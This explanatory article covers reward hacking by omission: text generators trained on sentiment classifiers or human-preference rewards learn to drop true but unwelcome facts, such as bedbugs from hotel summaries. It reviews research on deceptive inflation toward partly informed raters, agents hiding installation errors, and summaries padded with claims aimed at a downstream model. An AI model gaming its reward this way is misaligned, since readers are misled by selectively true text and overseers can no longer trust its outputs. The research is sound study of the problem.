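# Reward hacking by omission: how text generators trained on learned rewards leave out true but negative content

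## What does it mean to hack a reward by leaving things out?

Developers can train a language model by having a second program score the quality of its texts, then adjusting the model so that its later texts score higher. If texts score lower when they contain unwelcome facts, the model can learn to leave those facts out. This failure is called reward hacking by omission. Every sentence the model writes may still be accurate, so a check for false statements can miss the problem.

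Suppose a travel site uses a language model to summarise guest reviews. Reviews of one hotel mention a good location, friendly staff and bedbugs. The developers want summaries that are pleasant to read, so they train the model on a score for positive sentiment. Early in training, a typical summary reads "Well located, with friendly staff, but several guests found bedbugs." After several thousand more updates, it reads "Guests love the central location and the friendly staff." Both summaries are accurate, but the second omits the bedbugs, the one fact that would deter readers from booking.

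### How training on a reward works

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and being scored instead of by copying worked examples. Given a set of reviews, the policy assigns a probability to every summary it could write and draws one at random according to those probabilities. If it summarizes the hotel reviews a hundred times, some summaries will mention the bedbugs and others won't. When a policy "stops mentioning" the bedbugs, the share of summaries that mention them has fallen, perhaps to almost zero.

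The reference model is a copy of the policy from before reward training began. It does not change during training and serves as the baseline.

The score comes from a reward model, a network that takes in a text and puts out a number. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people pick the best of four texts written for the same input, then fitted a reward model to predict their picks. In each of many training cycles, the policy writes some texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of texts that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The algorithm uses only these scores, with no correct summary for comparison, so whatever feature of a text produced a high score becomes more common, whether or not the developers meant to reward it.

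This process tends to drift into strange text, so developers subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the score. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the policy with the reference model, and a weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is still valid and partly, in their style tasks, to keep the writing coherent and on topic. Policies allowed to move further from the reference model earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise cautions that hacking worsens as the policy drifts from the texts that the reward model learned from. But the penalty measures overall distance and has no term for whether the text keeps a particular fact.

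### How a classifier becomes a reward

A developer can also use a classifier as the reward model, instead of training one on human comparisons. A sentiment classifier labels texts as positive or negative, for instance to sort product reviews, and a toxicity classifier flags abusive language. Classifiers like these usually output a probability along with the label. The developer runs the classifier on the policy's outputs and passes the probability of the desired label, or some function of it, to the training algorithm as the reward.

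Ziegler and colleagues did this in a controlled test, training a classifier on Amazon reviews and having the policy continue passages from books. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative".

Using a classifier as a reward changes the kind of text it scores. People who write product reviews are seldom trying to raise a classifier's score, but reward training selects texts for high scores, so any pattern the classifier overrates will spread. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with Sudoku grids, whose validity is easy to check. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones that they deliberately labelled valid, all ending in a 7. The classifier still got 99.3%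 of held-out grids right. When they used it as the reward, about 85% of the generator's grids eventually ended in a 7 and the average reward rose above 0.8 out of 1, yet the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid produced 74.7% valid grids.

High accuracy at labelling is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will make a safe reward. The Sudoku failure depended on a planted labelling error, but the failure in the hotel example can occur without one, because a review that mentions bedbugs really is more negative.

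### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes the true reward, which represents what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which training uses instead. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that J_proxy(π₁) < J_proxy(π₂) while J_true(π₁) > J_true(π₂), where J is the expected reward. Switching from π₁ to π₂ then raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. In the hotel example, π₁ is the reference model, π₂ is the trained policy, the proxy is the sentiment score, and the true reward is how well a summary serves someone choosing a hotel.

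In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point, but the proxy leaves out some of the rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0, although the true scores are 1 and 2. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. Gaps in a proxy can therefore be harmless, but only if the weights happen to be right.

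Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, nearly every proxy is hackable. They prove that once every randomised policy is allowed, the only exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that is constant or that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The definition therefore gives a developer little help in judging whether a particular training run went wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which rules out silly cases such as optimising the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking then occurs when the optimised policy gets less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's language-model experiment, training without any penalty lowered the median true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best-tuned KL penalty gave 16.81. However, the "true" score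 came from a larger reward model, which may itself penalise bad news.

Other authors use looser definitions. Pang and colleagues also count cases where the true reward stays level, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts any high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility. The choice of definition matters for omission. Reward training might make the hotel summaries clearer but also remove mentions of bedbugs. Usefulness, averaged over all readers and all qualities of a summary, could then stay level or even rise, and this would not be hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. It is therefore sensible to decide what the true reward includes before measuring anything. For a review summary, it has to include telling readers about serious defects, and better prose does not make up for leaving them out.

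The literature on reward hacking has no settled way to classify omission. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys four main forms of reward hacking in language models: padding, agreement with the user's beliefs, fabricated reasoning, and the decline in quality that comes with too much optimisation. It mentions omission only in passing, noting that a model may suppress counterevidence while arguing for what a user already believes.

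Researchers have reported reward hacking by omission even when the omitted content was not negative. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned to write summaries of users from several sources of data. When the reward was based on the probability of the correct label, the summaries focused on the users' activities and included little from the other sources. The researchers called this reward hacking and attributed it to a few decisive details that changed the probability, while subtler details barely affected it. However, they based this on reading the summaries and did not count the lost facts.

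### Omission and its neighbours

An unwelcome fact can fare badly in several ways, and experiments that detect one of them are easily mistaken for evidence of another. The hotel reviews could give rise to any of these outputs:

| Output | What happened | What a reader learns about the bedbugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Guests love the central location and the friendly staff." | Omission | Nothing, and the summary looks complete |
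| "Central location, friendly staff and spotless, pest-free rooms." | False statement | The opposite of what guests reported |
| "Central location and friendly staff; a few guests had small housekeeping concerns." | Softening | That something minor was amiss |
| "These reviews cannot be summarised." | Refusal | Nothing, but the gap is plain to see |
| "The hotel stands near the old harbour, which dates from the 1700s." | Steering to another topic | Nothing, and nothing else about the guests' stays |

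Checking each claim in the output against the reviews shows that the claim of pest-free rooms is false, but it finds no error in the cheerful summary, because guests did love the location and the staff. If that summary leads a reader to assume that the rooms are fine, it is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. By default, the models should neither intentionally state untruths ("lying by commission") nor deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth" ("lying by omission"). When confidential information creates a conflict, OpenAI prefers refusing to answer over a lie of omission, and a lie of omission over a lie of commission. Preferring refusal makes sense in the hotel example too, since a traveller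 who gets no summary can still read the reviews. OpenAI's wording covers only deliberate omissions, but a policy trained on sentiment may leave out the bedbugs without doing so deliberately, which leaves the traveller no better off than a deliberate omission would.

There is no sharp line between softening a negative fact and omitting it. If guests found bedbugs and the text mentions only "small housekeeping concerns," readers can tell that something was wrong but not that it was bedbugs. Whether the fact counts as present depends on how it was written down beforehand. The text would count as including "guests complained about the rooms" but not "guests found bedbugs."

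Steering leaves out more than omission does. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square and receives an account of its monuments and national celebrations that leaves out the 1989 protests and massacre. OpenAI marks this answer as evading the point of the question. The cheerful hotel summary does address its subject, the guests' experience, but leaves out one part of it.

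### When an omission is a hack

Three conditions have to hold together before an omission counts as a hack.

The omitted fact must be true and in the source. If no review mentions bedbugs, the policy isn't at fault for leaving them out of the summary. With reviews, the fact is usually that guests reported something, so "Several guests reported bedbugs" is true even if the hotel disputes that there were any.

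The reader must need the fact, which is the hardest condition to settle because need depends on who is reading and why. Bedbugs matter to almost anyone who plans to sleep in the building, while a slow lift matters to a few. OpenAI's test of whether the information would materially change somebody's understanding is a workable guide, though two careful people could still disagree about the lift.

Finally, for an omission to count as reward hacking, reward training must have made it more likely. Language models drop facts for many reasons unrelated to the reward, so testing this requires comparing the trained policy with the reference model on the same reviews, with the same instructions and length limit. Suppose the reference model mentions the bedbugs in 70 of 100 summaries and the trained policy mentions them in 10. Reward training accounts for the drop of 60, but not for the 30 summaries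 in which the reference model already left the bedbugs out. A single summary cannot establish this effect, because the reference model might have written the same one. The comparison follows the baseline in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but applies it to one kind of fact instead of the whole reward.

### When leaving things out is legitimate

Readers don't need most of what a summary leaves out. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on human preferences copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening material. Training on a reward may well have taught them to skip it, but this was not a hack, because readers had no use for that material.

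A tight length limit justifies more omissions, as long as the least important facts are cut first. If there is room for only two of the hotel's three facts, the summary should leave out the friendly staff and keep the bedbugs. A length limit can explain why a summary omits both minor complaints and minor compliments, but not why it omits only complaints.

Removing insults is also legitimate, as long as the complaint stays. If a guest writes "the idiot at reception charged me twice," an editor can remove the insult and still report the double charge.

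Some tasks call for positive text. In positive reframing, a writer or a model adds a hopeful perspective to a negative text while keeping its underlying meaning, whereas sentiment transfer changes the meaning by swapping negative opinion words for positive ones. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, trained models for reframing with a sentiment classifier as one reward and a measure of preserved content as another. The content measure counts word sequences that the output shares with a reference rewrite, and its weight was fairly light, at 0.2 against 1 for sentiment. Their human raters scored preservation of meaning separately from positivity, so losing the content counts as failure even in this task. A fair reframing of the hotel reviews might be "Bedbugs spoiled the night, but the staff could not have been kinder."

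OpenAI permits one-sided writing on request. A user may ask for the case for a three-storey limit on city buildings and get only that case. Likewise, a hotel owner may order an advertisement that doesn't mention the hotel's insects. The permission depends on people knowing what kind of text they are reading. If the same cheerful sentences appeared under the heading "What our guests say", readers would take them for a fair summary. Where users expect objectivity, OpenAI's document does not allow third parties to introduce omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

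## Why does a learned reward pay for leaving out bad news?

Reward training makes a model more likely to leave out a fact when a summary without it scores higher than a similar summary with it. The size of the increase depends on the score gap and the strength of the KL penalty, and can be worked out by hand.

### From a gap in the score to a habit

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. For a set of reviews x and a possible summary y, the best policy gives y the probability

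π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each summary keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain where the formula comes from in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

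When β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned, by Bayes' rule, on the text being inoffensive. The same holds for a sentiment classifier, so a developer could get the optimal distribution by drawing summaries from the reference model and keeping each one with a probability equal to the classifier's estimate that it is positive. The policy can therefore omit the bedbugs without learning to write anything new, by producing more of the summaries that already left them out.

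To see how much more often, compare two summaries that differ only in whether they mention the bedbugs. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z(x) and leaves

π*(omit) / π*(include) = [π_ref(omit) / π_ref(include)] · exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the score gained by omitting. Training multiplies the odds of omission by exp(Δr/β).

Suppose the reference model mentions the bedbugs in 80% of its summaries, and leaving them out raises the reward by 2 points. The odds of omission start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e², about 7.4, which gives odds of 1.85 and an omission rate of about 65%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴, about 55, and the omission rate is about 93%.

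| β | Factor on the odds of omission | Share of summaries without the bedbugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 99.9% |

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward models so that scores on the reference model's texts had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. On that scale, with β = 0.1, an omission that raised the reward by half a standard deviation would have its odds multiplied by about 148, enough to raise the omission rate from 20% to 97%.

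The omission rate also depends on how a developer turns a classifier's output into a reward. Suppose a classifier gives the cheerful summary a 95% chance of being positive and the summary that mentions bedbugs a 30% chance. At β = 1, using this probability as the reward raises the omission rate from 20% to 32%. Using its logarithm raises the rate to 44%, and using the log-odds, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their sentiment test, raises it to 92%.

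The KL penalty only weakly resists the loss of a fact, even one that most of the reference model's summaries contain. If a policy never mentions the bedbugs and otherwise writes exactly as the reference model does in the 20% of summaries that leave them out, its KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β so that their sentiment policies ended up 10 nats away, even though those policies wrote only about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The penalty for omission is small because the reference model already leaves the bedbugs out fairly often. It would be much less likely to deny outright that there were any, so the penalty for a denial would be larger. The penalty would also protect better against omission if the reference model left the bedbugs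 out of only 1% of its summaries. The omission rate would then reach about 7% at β = 1 and 36% at β = 0.5.

Unlike the policy in the two-option example, a real policy can write a huge number of different summaries, and those that mention the bedbugs don't all score the same. The factor on the odds of omission is then the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's summaries that omit the bedbugs, divided by the same average over those that mention them. Because of the exponential, a few high-scoring texts dominate each average when β is small. If the phrase "small housekeeping concerns" barely lowers the sentiment score, summaries that use it will also become more likely, and the policy may learn to soften the complaint where the simple formula predicts omission.

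Training runs also stop short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward on their sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training continuations, their policies still earned clearly less than this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The percentages above are best read as the point training moves towards, so a run that ends early will omit less.

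### What happens without the penalty

As β shrinks towards zero, the exponential factor outweighs everything else. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty at all, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. In the hotel example, if the top-scoring summary leaves out the bedbugs, the optimal policy omits them every time, even if that summary beats its nearest rival by only a hundredth of a point.

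Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from a badly chosen reward. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would drive an unpenalised policy to a single text, which they consider a fault in itself because a language model should produce a range of texts. They note in a footnote that summarisation may be an exception, since a user often wants only the best summary of a document, though varied outputs still help with tasks such as gauging the model's uncertainty. Collapse alone therefore does not explain omission. If the reward gave proper weight to serious defects, the one remaining summary would mention the bedbugs. The reward must already favour omission, if only slightly, and training without the penalty then makes the omission certain.

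### Why the score misses the loss

The formula takes Δr as given, so the real question is why Δr should be positive when the reader is worse off.

A sentiment or toxicity classifier rewards leaving out bad news because it usually scores only the finished text. Suppose two hotels both have a good location and friendly staff, but one is clean and the other is infested. "Guests love the central location and the friendly staff" is a fair summary for the first hotel and a misleading one for the second, yet it gets the same score for both because the reviews are not part of the classifier's input. A more accurate classifier would not help, since the summary really is positive.

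Giving the classifier more input won't stop it from rewarding the omission of bad news unless what it measures also changes. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment test, the classifier received both the opening passage and the policy's continuation, but it still measured how positive the combined text was.

Pang and colleagues tried a reward that did compare the output with its source. The task was to write a summary of a cluster of news articles that every article supported, and the reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The classifier was right on 79% of held-out examples. After training, more than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the classifier's training data, where the shortest summary had seven tokens, so it had not learned how to score anything shorter. But they also grant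 that the articles technically support a nearly empty summary. On that view the classifier was correct, and the problem was that the reward didn't measure whether a summary was informative. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to omission, although the summaries left out good and bad news alike and no reader would take them for complete.

A reward model trained on human comparisons could in principle do better, but only if the raters check the summaries against the reviews. If they notice that a summary leaves out the bedbugs and mark it down, a reward model that also sees the reviews can learn to give such summaries lower scores.

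Ziegler and colleagues found signs that their raters had checked only part of what mattered. The raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The trained policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked mainly for copied sentences because that is a quick way to confirm accuracy.

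Looking for each sentence of the summary in the article worked well as a check on accuracy. In samples of 30 summaries per dataset, Ziegler and colleagues found 26 and 29 of the trained policy's summaries accurate, compared with 6 and 6 for the model before training. But this check can't catch important facts that the summary leaves out. Finding those takes longer, because the rater has to read the whole article and decide what in it matters. Feedback from hurried raters will therefore penalize inventions more reliably than omissions. Ziegler and colleagues did not measure omissions, so their experiment shows a weakness in the checking but not how many important facts went missing as a result.

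Comparing outputs side by side helps raters somewhat. Ziegler and colleagues showed them four outputs at a time, so a rater who had not read the hotel reviews could still learn about the bedbugs from any summary that mentioned them. This helps less as training proceeds. When the policy omits the bedbugs 20% of the time, all four summaries leave them out in fewer than one set in 500. At an omission rate of 93%, all four leave them out in about three sets out of four, and a rater looking at such a set has no hint that anything is missing.

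### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about partly informed raters. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on human comparisons described above, when the policy has access to everything relevant and the rater does not.

In Lang and colleagues' model, every episode has a true value, G. The rater sees only an observation of the episode, forms a belief about what happened, and estimates the value by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by that belief. This estimate is G_obs. Shown two episodes, the rater tends to pick the one with the higher G_obs, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over everything a policy does. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, standard training favours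 the policy with the highest J_obs. This policy looks best to the rater but may not have the highest J.

In the hotel example, what happened includes both the reviews and the summary, but the rater sees only the summary. Suppose a summary that warns of bedbugs is worth 9 points. A cheerful summary is worth 10 if there was nothing to warn about, because it is slightly nicer to read, and 2 if it hides a serious problem such as bedbugs. A rater who sees a cheerful summary and thinks there is a 5% chance that it hides such a problem will estimate its value at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2, or 9.6. That is higher than the 9 points for the honest warning, even though the cheerful summary of this hotel is worth only 2.

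Omission pays in this example because the rater slightly prefers pleasant reading and thinks it unlikely that anything is missing. These two conditions matter more than the exact numbers. The cheerful summary stops winning once the rater puts the chance of an omission above one in eight. And if the rater had no preference for cheerful text, so that a full warning was also worth 10, leaving out the bedbugs could never win.

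Lang and colleagues' main example has the same structure. A software agent has to install two packages, and the rater reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages when it installs the second package. If the log contains nothing about that package, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. When the rater considers hiding unlikely enough, training favours hiding. The researchers also simulated this example on a small scale with an artificial rater, and the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

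The theorem uses the terms *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*, which are defined from two kinds of error. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which G_obs exceeds G, counting episodes where it doesn't as zero. Its underestimation error is the average amount by which G exceeds G_obs, counted the same way. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it has a larger overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller underestimation error and a lower J, which amounts to putting too much effort into showing that it performs well. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Another example would be a hotel summary that quoted every review to look thorough.

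Now take a policy that is truly optimal but does not look best, and a policy that looks best but is not truly optimal. The theorem states that the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The reason fits in one line:

J_obs = J + overestimation error − underestimation error

The best-looking policy has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so the two error terms must account for the difference. Either its overestimation error is larger, which is called deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is smaller, which is called overjustification.

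Leaving the bedbugs out of a hotel summary is a form of deceptive inflation. "Deceptive" here means that false beliefs arise systematically because they serve some goal other than truth, and it doesn't imply intent. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which the policy can't control whether good or bad events happen, and the policy that looks best hides bad luck and reveals good luck even when doing so carries a penalty. A summariser is in much the same position, since it can't control whether the hotel has bedbugs and gains only by leaving them out.

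The theorem is more limited than its title suggests, however. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation and that raters weigh possibilities by calculating an expected value. Lang and colleagues call this second assumption unrealistic, though they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem compares fully optimised policies and includes no KL penalty. It guarantees one of two faults but does not determine which, so a team could train on partly informed raters and end up with padded summaries instead of incomplete ones. It also does not apply when the best-looking policy is truly optimal. Lang and colleagues explicitly set aside systems that tell the rater about their own results, so the hotel example stretches their framework by treating the finished summary as part of the situation that the rater observes.

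Even so, some obvious fixes do not work. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited supply. Removing the separate reward model doesn't help either, because Lang and colleagues show that the result also holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. They also consider a developer who knows exactly what raters believe on seeing each observation and corrects for it. This still leaves the answer undetermined in the software example, because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and comparisons cannot assign separate values to situations that look alike. Similarly, a rater who never opens the reviews sees the same cheerful summary for the clean hotel and the infested one.

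### Planted errors and honest correlations

The 2022 Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues shows that training can greatly amplify a small flaw in a reward. The mislabelled grids, which ended in a 7, made up only 0.05% of the classifier's training data, yet about 85% of the generator's grids came to end in a 7. The classifier's high accuracy on held-out grids had hidden the flaw. When Pang and colleagues sampled 1,000 invalid grids ending in a 7, the classifier accepted all of them.

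The amplification carries over to omission, and the odds formula suggests that omission needs much less of it. Only 0.1% of the correct continuations ended in a 7. If the generator started near that rate, its odds of producing a final 7 had to grow about 5,700-fold for the rate to reach 85%. For the rate of omitting the bedbugs to rise from 20% to 85%, the odds need to grow only about 23-fold.

Someone could have found and fixed the 500 bad labels in the planted error, but a sentiment classifier that gives higher scores to summaries without bedbugs has no bad labels to fix.

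A translation experiment in the same paper is a closer match. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on translations in which experts had marked the errors, so that it predicted whether each token was free of errors. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."). Those judgments were presumably fair, but they made adding an ellipsis a reliable way to earn reward. During training, the share of translations containing one rose above three quarters, even with a KL penalty (β = 0.1). The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, never passed 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only to imitate. In another translation experiment, where the reward model had seen hardly any repetitive text, the policy became repetitive even under a strong penalty.

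Omission is harder to spot than any of these failures. Anyone who knows the rules can see that a Sudoku grid is invalid, and a page full of stray ellipses looks odd at a glance, but the cheerful hotel summary looks fine until someone reads the reviews. Pang and colleagues used small, specialised models. They claim only that such failures can happen in reasonable settings, and they do not estimate how often.

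### Vague statements and decisive details

Later work has found that some learned rewards give higher scores to answers with less detail, though this finding is not specific to bad news. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one quality. To test vagueness, it used 100 questions about research on language technology. A language model rewrote each answer to touch on many aspects without detail, then rewrote it again to go deeper into one of them at roughly the same length. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the majority choice of human judges more than half the time. Three language models prompted to grade answers also chose the vague versions more often than people did.

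Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less often in the data used to train reward models, because vague statements are harder to prove wrong. A rater could object to the number, the pest or the month in "Several guests found bedbugs in March", but has nothing to object to in "Some guests commented on the rooms". If a reward model learns this pattern, it will reward softening bad news even if it has no general bias towards good news.

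The evidence for this explanation is thin so far. The study measured what reward models prefer but did not train a policy on them, and the human judges for the vagueness pairs were the researchers themselves. The questions were technical and had no unwelcome answers to leave out. In one respect the vague answers left out less, since they mentioned more topics than the specific ones. The preference for vague answers does seem to come largely from training data. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 extra pairs in which the worse answer was also vague, the share of pairs in which the models preferred the vague version fell by about 30 percentage points.

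Researchers at LinkedIn observed a different kind of selection in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where summaries of users kept mostly their activities. The policy condensed each member's profile, professional records and job searches into a short text. A larger language model then used that text, without the original sources, to predict whether the member would apply for a job. In one version, the reward was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, clipped to between −4 and 6. With two possible answers, this is the same log-odds form that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment.

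Such a reward keeps rising as the prediction becomes more confident, so training favors the sentences that move the prediction most. In the published example, a system administrator's summary became mostly repeated statements that the member had applied for similar roles before. It also claimed that the member's relevance score for such jobs was "extremely high", which describes nothing in the member's records and reads like an instruction to the model making the prediction. The summary from before training had mentioned specific skills such as Linux and Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, but the trained version left them out. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. Taken at face value, the odds formula implies that at this weight a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

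The researchers' grading only partly supports the idea that content disappeared. An LLM judge, whose scores human annotators checked, estimated that 80.1% of a member's sources left some trace in the summary under the log-probability reward, against 80.7% under a simpler reward that gave 1 point for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. Accuracy (84.7% against 89.5%) and conciseness (75% against 94%) differed more. A source can leave a trace in a summary even if most of its details are missing, so the coverage figures do not rule out the loss that the researchers saw when they read the texts, although the lost content was indecisive rather than unflattering.

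Under the simpler reward, more confidence in a correct prediction doesn't increase the reward, so a policy gains nothing by cutting a detail that leaves the answer unchanged. Likewise, a sentiment reward based only on the label "positive" should give a policy no reason to drop the bedbugs from a summary that is already labeled positive with them in it. Under a log-odds reward, dropping them increases the reward whenever it makes the text more positive, even if the label was never in doubt.

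## What happens when the reward is a sentiment or toxicity classifier?

Training a policy on a sentiment classifier makes its texts more positive, as intended, but it is harder to establish what the texts lose. In the early experiments, the policy continued a story or a review, so there was no source text whose facts it could leave out. The best-known toxicity experiments also had no source text, and they steered the output by means other than reinforcement learning.

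### Cheerful continuations

In their sentiment test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from books, using a classifier to simulate a person who always picks the most positive continuation. They then ran the task with real people, whom they asked to reward "positive and happy" continuations. A majority of three labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 of these human choices to the classifier-trained policy in 77% of 1,024 excerpts. The features that mark a satisfied customer in an Amazon review may not make a scene in a novel happy. The comparison somewhat favoured the human-trained policy, though, because the same labeling company supplied both its training data and the judges.

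In one published example, three people walk into a police station after a passage about villagers who are terrified of "these guys". In one continuation from before training, somebody asks, "Hello, can I help you?" After training on the human choices, an officer smiles in all three continuations, and in one of them his eyes twinkle as he listens. The excerpt doesn't say how the officer behaved, so the policy could make him friendly without contradicting it.

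In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to score higher on a film-review sentiment classifier. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The mean sentiment score on held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Training optimised this score directly, so the increase confirms that the training worked but doesn't show what disappeared from the texts.

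Anand and Getzen found directions in the network that make particular negative words more likely, such as one for "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless". Training left these directions almost unchanged. When they multiplied the activations feeding the most negative directions by ten, the mean score fell from 0.80 to 0.43. The policy had evidently kept its ability to write negative text but become less likely to use it. This fits the account of Korbak and colleagues, in which the optimal policy reweights texts that the reference model could already write.

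### The wedding parties

A more extreme case comes from OpenAI, where a team under Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the Ziegler paper, over-optimized a GPT policy against a model of positive sentiment. Whatever story the policy began with, it ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense within the story, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding party. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case as one of 26 anecdotes about machine learning, drawing on a 2022 blog post.

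There are two compatible explanations. Dharna and colleagues think the people who labelled the training data probably rated wedding stories as very positive repeatedly. Christiano's explanation is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor that was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding would score highest no matter how the story started.

The odds formula shows how a rare topic could become common. Suppose the reference model ends one story in 10,000 with a wedding, and a wedding earns one point more reward than any other ending. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a wedding by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so at the optimum about 69% of stories have one. These numbers are invented, and Dharna and colleagues give no training settings for the real case. That case is an anecdote, tested only on prompts from a fiction dataset, but one would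 expect the same result from any reward that scores the same text highest for every prompt. A hotel summariser trained to the same extreme would presumably praise every hotel in much the same words.

The wedding policy steers stories to another topic rather than hiding bad news. When a story opens at a deathbed and ends at a wedding, the policy has avoided the subject of death, but it hasn't withheld the true ending, because a story has none. The same is true of the friendly policeman and the film reviews. Omission can only be tested in a task with a source text, such as summarisation.

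### Summaries with less feeling

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August 2026), Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that had a clearly positive or negative tone. They first trained a reference model to imitate existing summaries, then trained some policies from it with PPO and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The PPO reward was a model of human preferences, so the experiment did not directly test sentiment classifiers as rewards. They used sentiment classifiers only to measure the results and kept them fixed throughout.

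The main measure was sentiment variance, meaning how widely the sentiment scores of the summaries spread across the dataset. If the summaries of angry posts and of happy posts both move towards a neutral tone, the variance falls. It fell in every setting (the percentages here are calculated from the published variances):

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Loss against the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
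| Reference model | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

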